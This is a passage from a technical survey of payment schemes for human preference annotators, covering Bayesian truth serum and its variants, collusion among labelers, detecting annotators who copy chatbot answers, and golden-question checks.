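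In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest annotators were more likely to reach any given score. On the sushi data this did not hold for every score, though honest rankings still earned clearly more than random ones. The new rule responded more strongly to an annotator's carelessness than the bonus-penalty payment did, but the comparison favours the new rule because every simulated annotator ranked every item. Unlike plain agreement, the bonus-penalty payment can work when each pair has only one label.

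Shuffling does not stop annotators from coordinating on a feature of the responses themselves. Chen, Feng and colleagues give the example of people who are supposed to rank texts by quality but rank them by the authors' institutions. Annotators who all prefer the longer response would agree on every pair in any order, and would earn 1 per pair instead of 0.36.

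## Bayesian truth serum

Paying annotators only for agreement underpays those who expect to be in the minority. Miller and colleagues' scoring-rule method solves this problem, but only if the collector knows what annotators believe about one another's answers. Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, obtains those beliefs by asking each annotator both to choose an answer and to forecast what share of annotators will choose each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted.

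### The two parts of the score

In the notation of Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use BTS as a reward for training a language model, an annotator who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + α × (sum over all answers j of x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j)).

Here x̄_k is the share of annotators who chose k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for k. The annotator's own forecast for answer j is y_j, and α is a positive weight, usually 1.

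The term ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) is the information score, which is positive when the chosen answer is more common than forecast. The sum is the forecast score, which is zero if the annotator's forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise. Annotators do best by forecasting the shares they really expect.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B, and everyone forecast 75% for A and 25% for B. The information score is ln(0.6/0.75) ≈ −0.22 for A and ln(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.47 for B, so the less popular answer scores higher. With α = 1, everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate forecast, and the total scores always add up to zero. Out of 100 annotators, 60 lose 0.28 each and 40 gain 0.42 each.

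### Why honest answers tend to be surprisingly common

In the product example from the previous section, 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A satisfied buyer forecasts that 71% of buyers will be satisfied, and a dissatisfied one forecasts 54%. The dissatisfied buyer therefore expects 46% of buyers to be dissatisfied, but knows that satisfied buyers forecast only 29%. The group's forecast must lie between these two figures, and averages about 36%. So to this buyer, "dissatisfied" will probably be more common than the group forecasts, though it will probably still be the minority answer.

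A satisfied buyer can reason the same way about "satisfied". The table shows each buyer's expected information score in a large group where everyone else is honest.

| Buyer's experience | Reports "satisfied" | Reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.19 | 0.15 |

The argument works because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think, a tendency psychologists have found many times. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) traces it to a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus expected more of their peers to be willing too. A rational person would make the same inference from a sample of one, although researchers first described it as a bias.

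### What the proof assumes

Prelec's proof assumes a common prior, which means that before forming a view, all respondents have the same beliefs about how answers might be distributed. Unlike the scoring-rule method, BTS doesn't require the collector to know this prior, but annotators still have to share it. If every buyer thinks the seller's products are good 80% of the time instead of 50%, a dissatisfied buyer still expects a score of 0.16 for honesty and −0.18 for lying. But if only one buyer thinks so and the others stay at 50%, that buyer expects −0.19 for an honest "dissatisfied" and −0.03 for a false "satisfied". Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real people with the same opinion make quite different forecasts.

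The proof also requires many respondents, and the number needed depends on the prior, which the collector doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012, revised 2014) gives an example with three people in which someone with a positive experience expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting it and 0.30 for denying it. This person forecasts that 76% of others will be positive. With so few people, the version of BTS for finite groups estimates the actual share from a single report and smooths it to either one-third or two-thirds, so the estimated share of positive answers stays below 76% even if everyone gives one.

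Finally, respondents' views must be exchangeable, meaning that anyone's view is equally good evidence about anyone else's. Different views must also lead to different forecasts. This second condition fails when everyone already knows how opinion divides. If all annotators know that 60% of people prefer long summaries, they all forecast 60%, and both answers have an information score of ln 1 = 0. The condition also fails for people who know that their taste is unusual, because they learn nothing new about the others from their own reaction.

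The logarithms also cause a practical problem if even one annotator forecasts 0% for an answer. The geometric mean of that answer's forecasts is then zero, so the score is undefined or infinite. A collector can avoid this by rejecting forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Robust BTS for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes's own rule, Robust BTS, works for any group of at least three people, but only for questions with two possible answers. Ana gives her answer and her forecast y_Ana of the share who will answer 1. The collector then takes Ben's forecast y_Ben and moves it in the direction of Ana's answer:

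y′ = y_Ben + δ if Ana answers 1, and y_Ben − δ if she answers 0, where δ is the smaller of y_Ben and 1 − y_Ben.

Ana's pay is the sum of two quadratic scores, one for y′ and one for her own forecast. The score for a forecast y is 2y − y² if Cleo answers 1 and 1 − y² if Cleo answers 0.

Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from a wrong forecast is the square of its distance from one's true belief, so Ana wants y′ as close as possible to what she believes about Cleo. Suppose Ana is a dissatisfied buyer and Ben is a satisfied one who forecasts 71%. If Ana knew Ben's experience as well as her own, she would expect Cleo to be satisfied with probability 59%. An honest answer from Ana moves Ben's forecast down to 42%, 16 percentage points from 59%, while a false one moves it up to 100%, 41 percentage points away. Honesty also scores better if Ben is dissatisfied. Averaging over both cases,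 Ana expects 0.66 points from this part for an honest answer and 0.54 for a false one.

The total score is between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money and a forecast of 0% cannot incur an infinite penalty. The method still requires a common prior. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) applies Robust BTS to a setting close to preference labeling. Panels of at least three applicants review each proposal and forecast how many of the other reviewers will approve it. High scorers can win some of the available places, which gives applicants a reason to read the proposals carefully.

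### Variants without a forecast of this kind

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) does not use the forecast question. As in the previous section, it pays an annotator 1/R for matching a peer's answer, where R is the share of people who give that answer. Annotators must agree on these shares beforehand, and an annotator's own view must raise the probability that a peer shares it by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. This holds for the dissatisfied buyer, whose experience raises the probability of "dissatisfied" from 35% to 46% and lowers that of "satisfied" from 65% to 54%. The expected payment is then 0.46/0.35 ≈ 1.3 for honesty and 0.54/0.65 ≈ 0.8 for lying.

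*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) allows people to have different beliefs. Each person gives a forecast before seeing the item and an answer afterwards. The collector uses the answer to adjust the person's forecast, much as Robust BTS does with a peer's forecast, and scores the result against another person's answer. This method also works only for questions with two possible answers.

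Both variants reduce to paying for agreement when annotators compare two responses in random order. Each position wins half the time, so Peer Truth Serum pays 2 for any match. Before seeing the responses, everyone forecasts 50%, whatever they believe about the quality of language models. BTS asks for the forecast after the annotator has read the responses, which can reveal more because the annotator may have noticed something that most others will miss.

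### The surprisingly popular answer

BTS is a rule for paying people and does not identify the right answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same two questions to choose an answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that receives more votes than people predicted on average, and it requires no payments.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule selects "no".

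Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so their forecasts fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, lower than forecast. Under ideal conditions like these, the rule always picks the best answer given the evidence people have. Weighting votes by confidence cannot do the same. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels, where the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

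They tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to 50% and so rarely overturned the majority. For an artwork worth $100,000, an average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, and a panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance, because everyone knew that most art is cheap. The rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

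All these questions have correct answers that some respondents could know. If the evidence available to the whole group is misleading, the rule can be wrong too. The rule also gives people who care about the result a new way to influence it. They can forecast a low share for their favourite answer, which makes that answer more likely to be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by their BTS scores to discourage this.

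### Tests with people

Weaver and Prelec tested BTS payments by asking people which names, brands and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying, careless or mistaken. In two experiments, some people also earned 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The table gives the share of fake items that people in each group claimed to know.

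| Payment | Experiment 1 (133 people) | Experiment 2 (117 students) |
|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| BTS | 14% | 13% |
| BTS and the bonus | 14% | 16% |

Recognition of real items hardly changed under BTS alone, so people had not simply become reluctant to say yes. In another experiment, people had a bonus for claiming to recognise items. Those under BTS claimed to recognise 21% of the fakes, and those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52%. BTS also brought answers about a hypothetical $4 donation close to real behaviour. Without BTS, 76% said they would vote for the donation, and with it 47% did. When the money was real, 44% voted for it.

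BTS did not correct honest mistakes. Under BTS, 54% of people still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it resembles "interjection". The scores also do not identify the truth when most people exaggerate. In Experiment 1's group with only the bonus, claiming to know a fake item would have earned 0.23 on average, while denying knowledge of it would have earned 0.08.

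Participants had heard that BTS rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so some of the effect may come from this belief rather than the payments. To separate the two, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people according to earlier BTS scores without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. These people claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the payments. However, they gave no forecasts, and their own answers did not affect the scores.

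*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger test with the opposite result. It asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% under BTS, while honest reporting would give 50%. But one person's flips give no information about anyone else's, so in theory BTS gives people no incentive to report them honestly. Most of the improvement probably came from telling people that an algorithm was checking for truthfulness. In a similar test with dice, showing people their scores in addition to telling them this made no significant difference.

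More recent tests have been less favourable. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and collected data from 877 people. They expected BTS to make people more willing to agree with socially undesirable statements, for example about age and sex, but people under BTS agreed with them less, by about a third of a standard deviation. Paying part of the bonus halfway through to build trust did not help. Neville and Williams concede that they may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing, in which case lower agreement could be more honest. An earlier preregistered study, Schönegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to reproduce an effect Schönegger had previously found.

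Many of these experiments don't strictly test the theory, because they paid a fixed bonus to the top third or top half of scorers, and BTS guarantees only that honesty gives the highest average score, not the best chance of a bonus. All but the first of Weaver and Prelec's recognition experiments paid in proportion to the score, and their results are the best evidence that the payments themselves work. None of these studies asked people to compare language-model responses, so the effect of BTS on preference labels is still unknown.

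### What it would cost for preference labels

Robust BTS suits the usual two-choice setup that Liu and colleagues describe, but it needs at least three labels per pair, each with a forecast, and most datasets have only one label per pair. Ordinary BTS needs more labels. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the difference in score between claiming and denying an item was fairly stable for groups of 10 to 36 people, but the questions were about recognition, and the differences between real and fake items were large.

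Weaver and Prelec point out that a collector can ask a small random sample for forecasts and then score everyone else's answers against them. This saves effort when thousands of people answer the same question, but saves little when each pair of responses is new and gets only three labels.

The payments must also be large enough to motivate careful reading, and noisy labels make this difficult. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If each answer is an independent draw around a stable preference, annotators follow their own preference about 80% of the time, and two people with identical tastes agree on only 68% of pairs.

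With three such annotators per pair, Robust BTS pays an honest annotator an average of 1.54 points, and someone who clicks without reading and forecasts 50% an average of 1.43. If careful reading takes effort worth 10 cents to the annotator, a point has to be worth about 94 cents to make up for it. The average payment is then about $1.45 per label, or $4.34 per pair. Subtracting half a point from every score would reduce this to about 98 cents per label without leaving honest annotators owing money. A developer could also collect extra labels for only one pair in twenty, without telling annotators which ones, but each point would then have to be worth twenty times as much to give the same incentive.

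BTS is most worth the extra cost when only a few annotators may notice a real error. Suppose response a contains a mistake that only a quarter of annotators spot. Those who spot it choose b and expect 30% of annotators to do the same, while the others choose a and expect only 10% to choose b. Payments based on plain agreement would average about 0.25 for choosing b and 0.75 for choosing a. Under BTS, b has an information score of 0.64 and a has −0.12. The surprisingly popular rule would also select b, because its 25% share exceeds the average forecast of 15%.

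If the two responses differ only in length, the same numbers mean that annotators underestimated how many people like short answers, not that short answers are better. BTS can still give both groups a reason to report their taste honestly if they are unsure how common it is. But annotators who label many similar pairs and see their scores will learn how opinion is split. As their forecasts become more accurate, the information scores of both answers approach zero, and so does the reward for an honest answer.

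## Collusion against peer-based payments

In a truthful equilibrium, no annotator gains by being the only one to lie, but annotators who change their reports together may earn more than honest ones. A shared habit, such as picking the longer response, can coordinate them without any communication.

### Several equilibria at once

Honesty is usually one equilibrium among several. In the product example, honest buyers average −0.63 points under the logarithmic rule. If all buyers report "satisfied" whatever their experience, each earns ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34. No buyer gains by deviating, since reporting "dissatisfied" among such peers would earn only ln 0.54 ≈ −0.62. Everyone reporting "dissatisfied" is also an equilibrium, but each buyer then earns only −0.77.

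A collector who knows how buyers' experiences are related can fix this. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that for questions with two answers, the right scoring rule and a small change to the payments make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. The result requires one answer to be more common than the other. In the product example, a crowd that reversed every report would stand out because only 35% of its reports would be "satisfied", instead of the expected 65%. When annotators compare two responses in random order, a reversed crowd can't be distinguished from an honest one because each position wins half the time.

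The rules that subtract agreement on different tasks need no such knowledge, and they pay nothing when annotators give the same answer to every task. But they pay a crowd in which everyone reverses their answers as much as an honest one, and changing the formula can't prevent this.

### The relabelling limit

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, without outside knowledge, no payment rule can always pay annotators strictly more for answering honestly than for agreeing to relabel all their answers in the same way.

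Imagine a mirror image of the product, for which every satisfied buyer becomes a dissatisfied one and vice versa. Honest reports about the original then follow the same pattern as reversed reports about the mirror image, and buyers have the same beliefs about one another's reports. A rule that sees only the reports must pay the same in both cases, so

honest pay (original) = reversed pay (mirror image),

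honest pay (mirror image) = reversed pay (original).

If honesty pays more than reversal for the original, it must pay less for the mirror image. The theorem covers any number of labels and applies to rules that require forecasts.

Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism makes honesty pay as much as any relabelling, which is the best a collector can hope for, and more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. It asks annotators for an answer and a forecast, then pays individuals for agreeing with their peers but pays the group as a whole for disagreement. Colluders who know one another's strategies use that knowledge to agree, which raises their individual pay but lowers the group's total.

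Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky, because it takes extreme coordination and earns nothing extra. That is reassuring if annotators only want money. A group that wants to damage the model could accept earning no more than it would for honest reports, though it would have to include nearly everyone. Under some rules, one annotator can reverse labels alone without losing money. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, point out that someone who flips every report still earns the maximum under a rule based on determinants, even though that rule has unusually strong guarantees of honesty. The bonus-penalty payment is safer in this respect, because an annotator who alone flips every report in the example with 80% accuracy earns −0.24 instead of 0.24.

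### Which coalitions payments can deter

A collector with more information can do better than a tie. Jurca and Faltings's *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009) assumes that the collector knows the probabilities behind people's experiences and compares each report with several others instead of one. The cheapest rule that makes honesty an equilibrium is easy to exploit because it pays only when all reports agree. The paper's alternative pays an annotator when all but one of the other reports agree with theirs.

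Suppose four buyers rate the product. A buyer who reports "satisfied" earns 1 if exactly two of the other three also report "satisfied", and one who reports "dissatisfied" earns 1.35 if exactly two of the others also report "dissatisfied". Contradicting a unanimous group earns a tiny amount. When the others are honest, a satisfied buyer expects 0.33 for telling the truth and 0.24 for lying, while a dissatisfied buyer expects 0.45 for telling the truth and 0.33 for lying. If everyone agrees to report "satisfied", nobody earns anything and each buyer would gain slightly by switching, so the agreement is unstable. The method needs at least four reports because it pays the two answers for different splits among the other buyers, and with fewer reports the others can split in at most one way.

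Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by who joins, whether members can follow different strategies, and whether they can pay one another. They leave out coalitions whose members can pay one another but must all follow the same strategy, which they consider unrealistic.

| Who colludes | Strategies | Side payments | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The same | No | Honesty can be the only equilibrium |
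| Everyone | Different | No | Lying equilibria remain, but each can leave at least one colluder worse off than honesty |
| Some | The same | No | Honesty could be the only equilibrium in every simulated case, but there is no general proof |
| Some | Different | No | Honesty can be the only equilibrium, and sometimes the best choice whatever the other colluders do |
| Some | Different | Yes | Honesty can maximise the coalition's total pay, even if only one report comes from outside it |
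| Everyone | Different | Yes | Nothing, because the coalition simply chooses whatever earns the most in total |

If more than half of the annotators collude, peer-based payments cannot make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do, because the colluders' reports can cancel out any pattern in the honest ones. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, this protection added almost nothing to the cost when less than a third of the annotators colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. Collusion with side payments mostly describes one person with many accounts, who doesn't care which account gets the money. Protection against such a person becomes very expensive once they control more than half of the reports.

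The deals without side payments in the table assume that colluders agree on a plan before they see the item. If they talk after seeing it, Ana may know exactly what her peers will report, and therefore what each answer will pay her. One answer then pays at least as well as the other regardless of what she thinks of the item, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly better for her both when she believes the first answer and when she believes the second.

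These results are hard to apply to preference labels. They require at least four labels per pair and a good estimate of how often annotators agree. When responses are in random order, everyone reversing their labels is still an equilibrium, for the reason given above. Jurca and Faltings also assume that colluders either base a report on their own experience or always give the same answer, which leaves out anyone who reports on some other feature of the item.

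### When everyone picks the longer response

Response length is such a feature. Suppose Ana compares a with a′, Ben compares a″ with a′, and Cleo compares a″ with a. Under the bonus-penalty payment, Ana earns 2 if her answer matches Ben's but not Cleo's, and loses 2 if it matches Cleo's but not Ben's.

Suppose all three pick the longer response, and a is longer than a′. If a″ is the longest of the three, Ben and Cleo both pick it, and if it is the shortest, they both reject it. Ana's reward and penalty cancel in either case. If a″ is between the other two in length, Ben picks a″ over a′ and Cleo picks a over a″, so Ana earns 2. This happens a third of the time, whether a or a′ is longer. Each annotator therefore earns 2/3 ≈ 0.67 points on average. Honest annotators who are right 80% of the time average 0.24, and would earn 0.67 only if they never made a mistake.

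This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem that honesty pays at least as much as any other shared equilibrium strategy. The theorem assumes that each report depends only on the annotator's own judgment of quality and on private randomness, so it doesn't cover reports based on length.

A single annotator has no reason to start picking longer responses if length is unrelated to quality, since this earns nothing among honest peers. But when a share q of peers already do it, Ana's expected pay is

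0.24 × (1 − q) for honest work, and 0.67 × q for picking the longer response.

Picking the longer response pays more once q exceeds about 26%. If careful reading takes effort that Ana values at 0.12 points, the threshold falls to 13%. An honest crowd can therefore stay honest with a few lazy members, but may switch to picking the longer response if their number grows.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that similar examples exist for every payment rule that works without prior knowledge and for any group of three or more annotators. Suppose annotators can observe both the quality of a response and an irrelevant cue, and both follow the same statistical pattern. The rule pays the same for reporting either, because the two kinds of report are indistinguishable. If judging quality takes effort and seeing the cue does not,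 everyone is better off reporting the cue.

Such cues are easy to find. Gao and colleagues note that annotators could compute one from an item's description with a hash function, which turns text into a seemingly random number. Annotators could more simply pick the response whose first word comes first in the alphabet. The collector cannot anticipate every such rule, and Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with trusted evaluations, which the next section discusses.

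### Conditioning on a chatbot's answer

Chatbots are an especially convenient cue because annotators can consult them on almost any question without arranging anything with one another. Chatbot answers may also be correct more often than not, so an annotator who copies them can earn well even among honest peers. But the collector can consult a chatbot too, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend the correlated agreement rule.

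The collector first asks a chatbot to label the tasks and sorts them by its answer, Z. For each answer k, the collector then calculates how much more often two annotators report h and l together than they would if their reports were unrelated:

Δ(h, l | k) = P(h and l | Z = k) − P(h | Z = k) × P(l | Z = k).

Scoring then works as in ordinary correlated agreement, which subtracts agreement on different tasks from agreement on the same task, except that the two different tasks must be ones to which the chatbot gave the same answer.

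In this example, honest annotators are right 80% of the time, the collector's chatbot is right 70% of the time, and copiers submit exactly the same labels as that chatbot.

| Annotator and peer | Ordinary correlated agreement | Conditioned on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| One honest, one copier | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

When the chatbot chose the first response, a copier always chooses it too. Among these tasks, the copier's agreement with a peer is therefore the same on one task as on another, so the copier scores zero. Honest annotators still score above zero because they tend to notice the same chatbot mistakes.

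A chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose it gives its usual answer 90% of the time on each request, and that answer is right 70% of the time. Two copiers now score 0.12, because the collector can't fully infer their labels from its own, while two honest annotators score 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues prove two results, which differ in how well the collector's labels must account for the copiers' labels. Under the strong assumptions, a copier's label adds almost no information about the truth once the collector's label is known, and almost none about another copier's label once the truth is known too. No strategy then beats honesty by more than a small error. Under the weak assumption, two honest judgments must share more information, given the collector's label, than either two chatbot labels or a chatbot label and an honest judgment. Honesty then beats "naive"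 cheating, in which an annotator judges some tasks honestly and guesses or copies on the rest. The last example meets the weak assumption, since the values are 0.16 for two honest annotators, 0.12 for two copiers, and 0.03 for an honest annotator paired with a copier.

The weak assumption doesn't protect against annotators who combine their own judgment with the chatbot's. In the counterexample, an annotator's own judgment predicts a peer's judgment perfectly when it is "no" but not when it is "yes". The reverse is true of chatbot labels. Both annotators can do better than they would by being honest if they report "no" only when their own judgment and the chatbot's label are both "no". If the collector's labels leave an unexplained correlation of size d between the copiers' labels, there is a case where such a strategy beats honesty by at least 8d², or 0.08 for d = 0.1. The strategy requires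 reading the responses as well as asking the chatbot, so it is unlikely to appeal to annotators who want to save effort.

### How well conditioning works on real labels

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons and on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They had each of five language models produce three independent sets of labels, to simulate two cheaters and the collector. The strong assumptions failed even when all three sets came from the same model, because the cheaters' labels remained correlated after conditioning on the collector's. The weak assumption generally held when the collector and the cheaters used the same model, but when the collector used a different one, much more of the correlation often remained.

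They then replaced some real annotators with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of annotators copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label in the dataset 90% of the time. The table shows each method's AUC on MultiPref, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the 10th percentile of each method's AUC across trials.

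| Method | Mean AUC | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| EM with the Dawid-Skene model | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | **0.85** | **0.77** |

In their worst trials, the older methods rated cheaters above real annotators more often than not. EM has the same weakness here as with the copied list, because it treats agreement among copiers as accuracy. When all the cheaters answered at random or favoured the common label, EM was often the better method. Conditioning also helped much less on the social media comments, where it raised correlated agreement's mean AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. Conditioning on chatbot labels for half the tasks was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all cases.

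These tests favour the method because the collector used the same model as the cheaters. Real annotators choose from many models and may not reveal which one they use. The models in the tests are also weak by current standards, and the method becomes less useful on questions with correct answers as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the first example were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, honest annotators would score only 0.03, because the chatbot would make few mistakes for them to notice. On matters of taste, people may still agree with one another in ways a chatbot doesn't predict.

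The same idea works better for cues that the collector can measure exactly. If the collector sorts comparisons by which response is longer, instead of by a chatbot's answer, an annotator who always picks the longer one scores zero. However, each additional cue divides the tasks into smaller groups, which makes the scores noisier.

### What people did when paid by their peers' reports

In theory, people can earn more by colluding, and the first experiment on the question, which Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2014, suggests that they notice this and act on it. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), participants repeatedly received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed them what they could earn but did not explain the mathematics or purpose of the payments. People who received a flat fee reported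 truthfully more often than those whose pay depended on other people's reports. Gao and colleagues describe the second group as having colluded on uninformative equilibria, though they also cite three other studies in which participants reported honestly.

Kong and colleagues raise two objections to applying the Mechanical Turk result more widely. Reporting the signal took hardly any effort, and nobody told participants that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real collector would have reason to tell them. The first objection matters a lot for preference labels, because a flat fee worked well when people only had to report a signal they already had, but it gives annotators no reason to read two long responses. The study is better evidence that paying for agreement can undermine honesty people would have offered anyway than that flat fees are enough for preference labeling.

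The result may also depend on the payment rule. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that annotators who adjust their strategies in response to past payments can converge on honesty under correlated agreement, a rule that pays nothing for constant answers. The theorem covers a broad family of learning methods, though a revised version had to add a condition after a reader found a problem with the proof. The theorem does not show whether people learn in this way.

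### Peers who want to cause harm

Some annotators may sabotage the labels regardless of how it affects their pay. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) study crowds that contain such adversaries alongside people who only want to maximise their pay. The adversaries' reports make the collected labels worse and distort the payments that keep the others honest. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* describes Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang's mechanism as robust to a small fraction of adversaries.

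The bonus-penalty payment shows why the fraction of adversaries has to be small. If a share q of peers reverse their reports, honest pay falls from 0.24 to 0.24 × (1 − 2q), which is 0.19 with 10% adversaries and 0.12 with 25%. At 25%, an annotator whose effort is worth 0.12 points has no reason to read the responses. Adversaries who know Ana's judgment and determine her pay can do more harm, because each can contradict her in Ben's role or agree with her in Cleo's. Her expected pay for honesty is then 0.24 × (1 − q) − 2q, which turns negative at about 11% adversaries.

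This threshold is low because the average reward for honesty is small compared with the 2 points that Ana can win or lose on one comparison. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about paying people to check computations on a blockchain. The payments withstand some malicious participants if honesty pays much better than lying and no single payment is very large. To design such payments, they insert some items of known type and assume that the collector has a nearly correct estimate of how common each type is.

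### Conditions for resisting collusion

Peer-based payments resist collusion best when colluders are few and cannot choose their peers. If 10% of annotators collude by always picking the longer response, and the collector draws peers at random from all annotators, the colluders average 0.07 points per comparison, while honest work would earn them 0.22. If they could arrange to be one another's peers, they would earn 0.67. A collector should therefore recruit widely, assign peers at random, prevent people from opening several accounts, and keep annotators from discussing a pair until they have all labeled it.

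These precautions do little when most annotators can see the same cue and would rather label by it than read the responses. The collector then has to either know the cue well enough to condition on it or base part of the pay on information from outside the crowd. Outside information is also the only way to pay an honest crowd more than one that reverses every label.

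## Checking annotators with golden questions

The most direct source of outside information is a question whose answer the collector already knows. A collector can mix these golden questions in with the ordinary ones, count how many an annotator gets right, and base part of the pay on the result. How well this works depends on what annotators do once they know about the test.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

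Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A company announces a payment rule, an annotator decides how carefully to work, and the company sees the labels but not the effort. Two related papers apply the idea to preference data. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the model from the first section, in which an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write the effort parameter as θ and let it stand for other measures of care too, such as the β of the Boltzmann model. Both papers assume that

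annotator's utility = (value of the pay) − (cost of effort η),

company's utility = (value of labels made with effort η) − (pay).

If the company could see η, it would ask for the ideal level and pay just enough to compensate for it. Instead, it pays according to a test of n labels and earns less. This shortfall exists only because annotators dislike risk and want compensation for the chance that bad luck on the test lowers their pay. An annotator who cared only about average pay would work just as hard with one checked label as with a thousand, provided the reward was large enough.

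### Expert checks and repeated questions

A company can compare labels with an expert's, or ask the annotator the same question twice. Under either method, a checked label passes with probability

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how informative the check is. A coin-flipper passes half the time.

For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If p and p_e are both 0.9, c is 0.64 and a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of pairs. If both are 0.7, c is 0.16 and agreement falls to 58%, which is hard to distinguish from coin-flipping. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, a company would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator for a reasonably reliable verdict, even with an ideal test. A company that can afford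 that many expert judgments might as well have the experts do the labeling.

For repeated questions, c = 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that an attentive annotator gives a different answer the second time. These questions require no expert, and it doesn't matter whether the annotator's taste is unusual. In simulations with δ = 0.02, repeated questions usually gave the company better results than expert checks, especially on a dataset with many close comparisons.

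Real annotators may be much less consistent than that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a 68% repeat rate, which implies c = 0.36 if the annotators were always attentive. That is still better than an expert check on pairs where people split 70 to 30, but worse where they split 90 to 10.

### How many golden questions it takes

Golden questions with clear answers avoid most of this noise. Suppose a company wants to separate annotators who get 90% of them right from those who get 60% right, and to misclassify each type at most 5% of the time. The shortest test that does this has 24 questions and a pass mark of 19. The more accurate annotators fail it 2.8% of the time, and the less accurate ones pass it 4.0% of the time.

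Shorter tests are much less reliable. With two questions and no mistakes allowed, 19% of the good annotators fail and 36% of the bad ones pass. Smaller differences in accuracy take far more questions to detect, roughly 130 to separate 90% from 80%.

When bad annotators are rare, good annotators can make up a large share of those who fail even the 24-question test. If 50 of 1,000 annotators are bad, about 48 bad and 26 good ones fail, so about a third of those who lose the bonus did careful work.

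### Why annotators drift towards the pass mark

The calculation treats accuracy as fixed, but annotators can adjust it. Suppose the company uses 240 golden questions and a pass mark of 190, about the same percentage as before. An annotator with 85% accuracy now passes more than 99% of the time and has no financial reason to work harder. To keep annotators at 90%, the company has to raise the pass mark towards 90%, and then careful annotators sometimes fail by chance.

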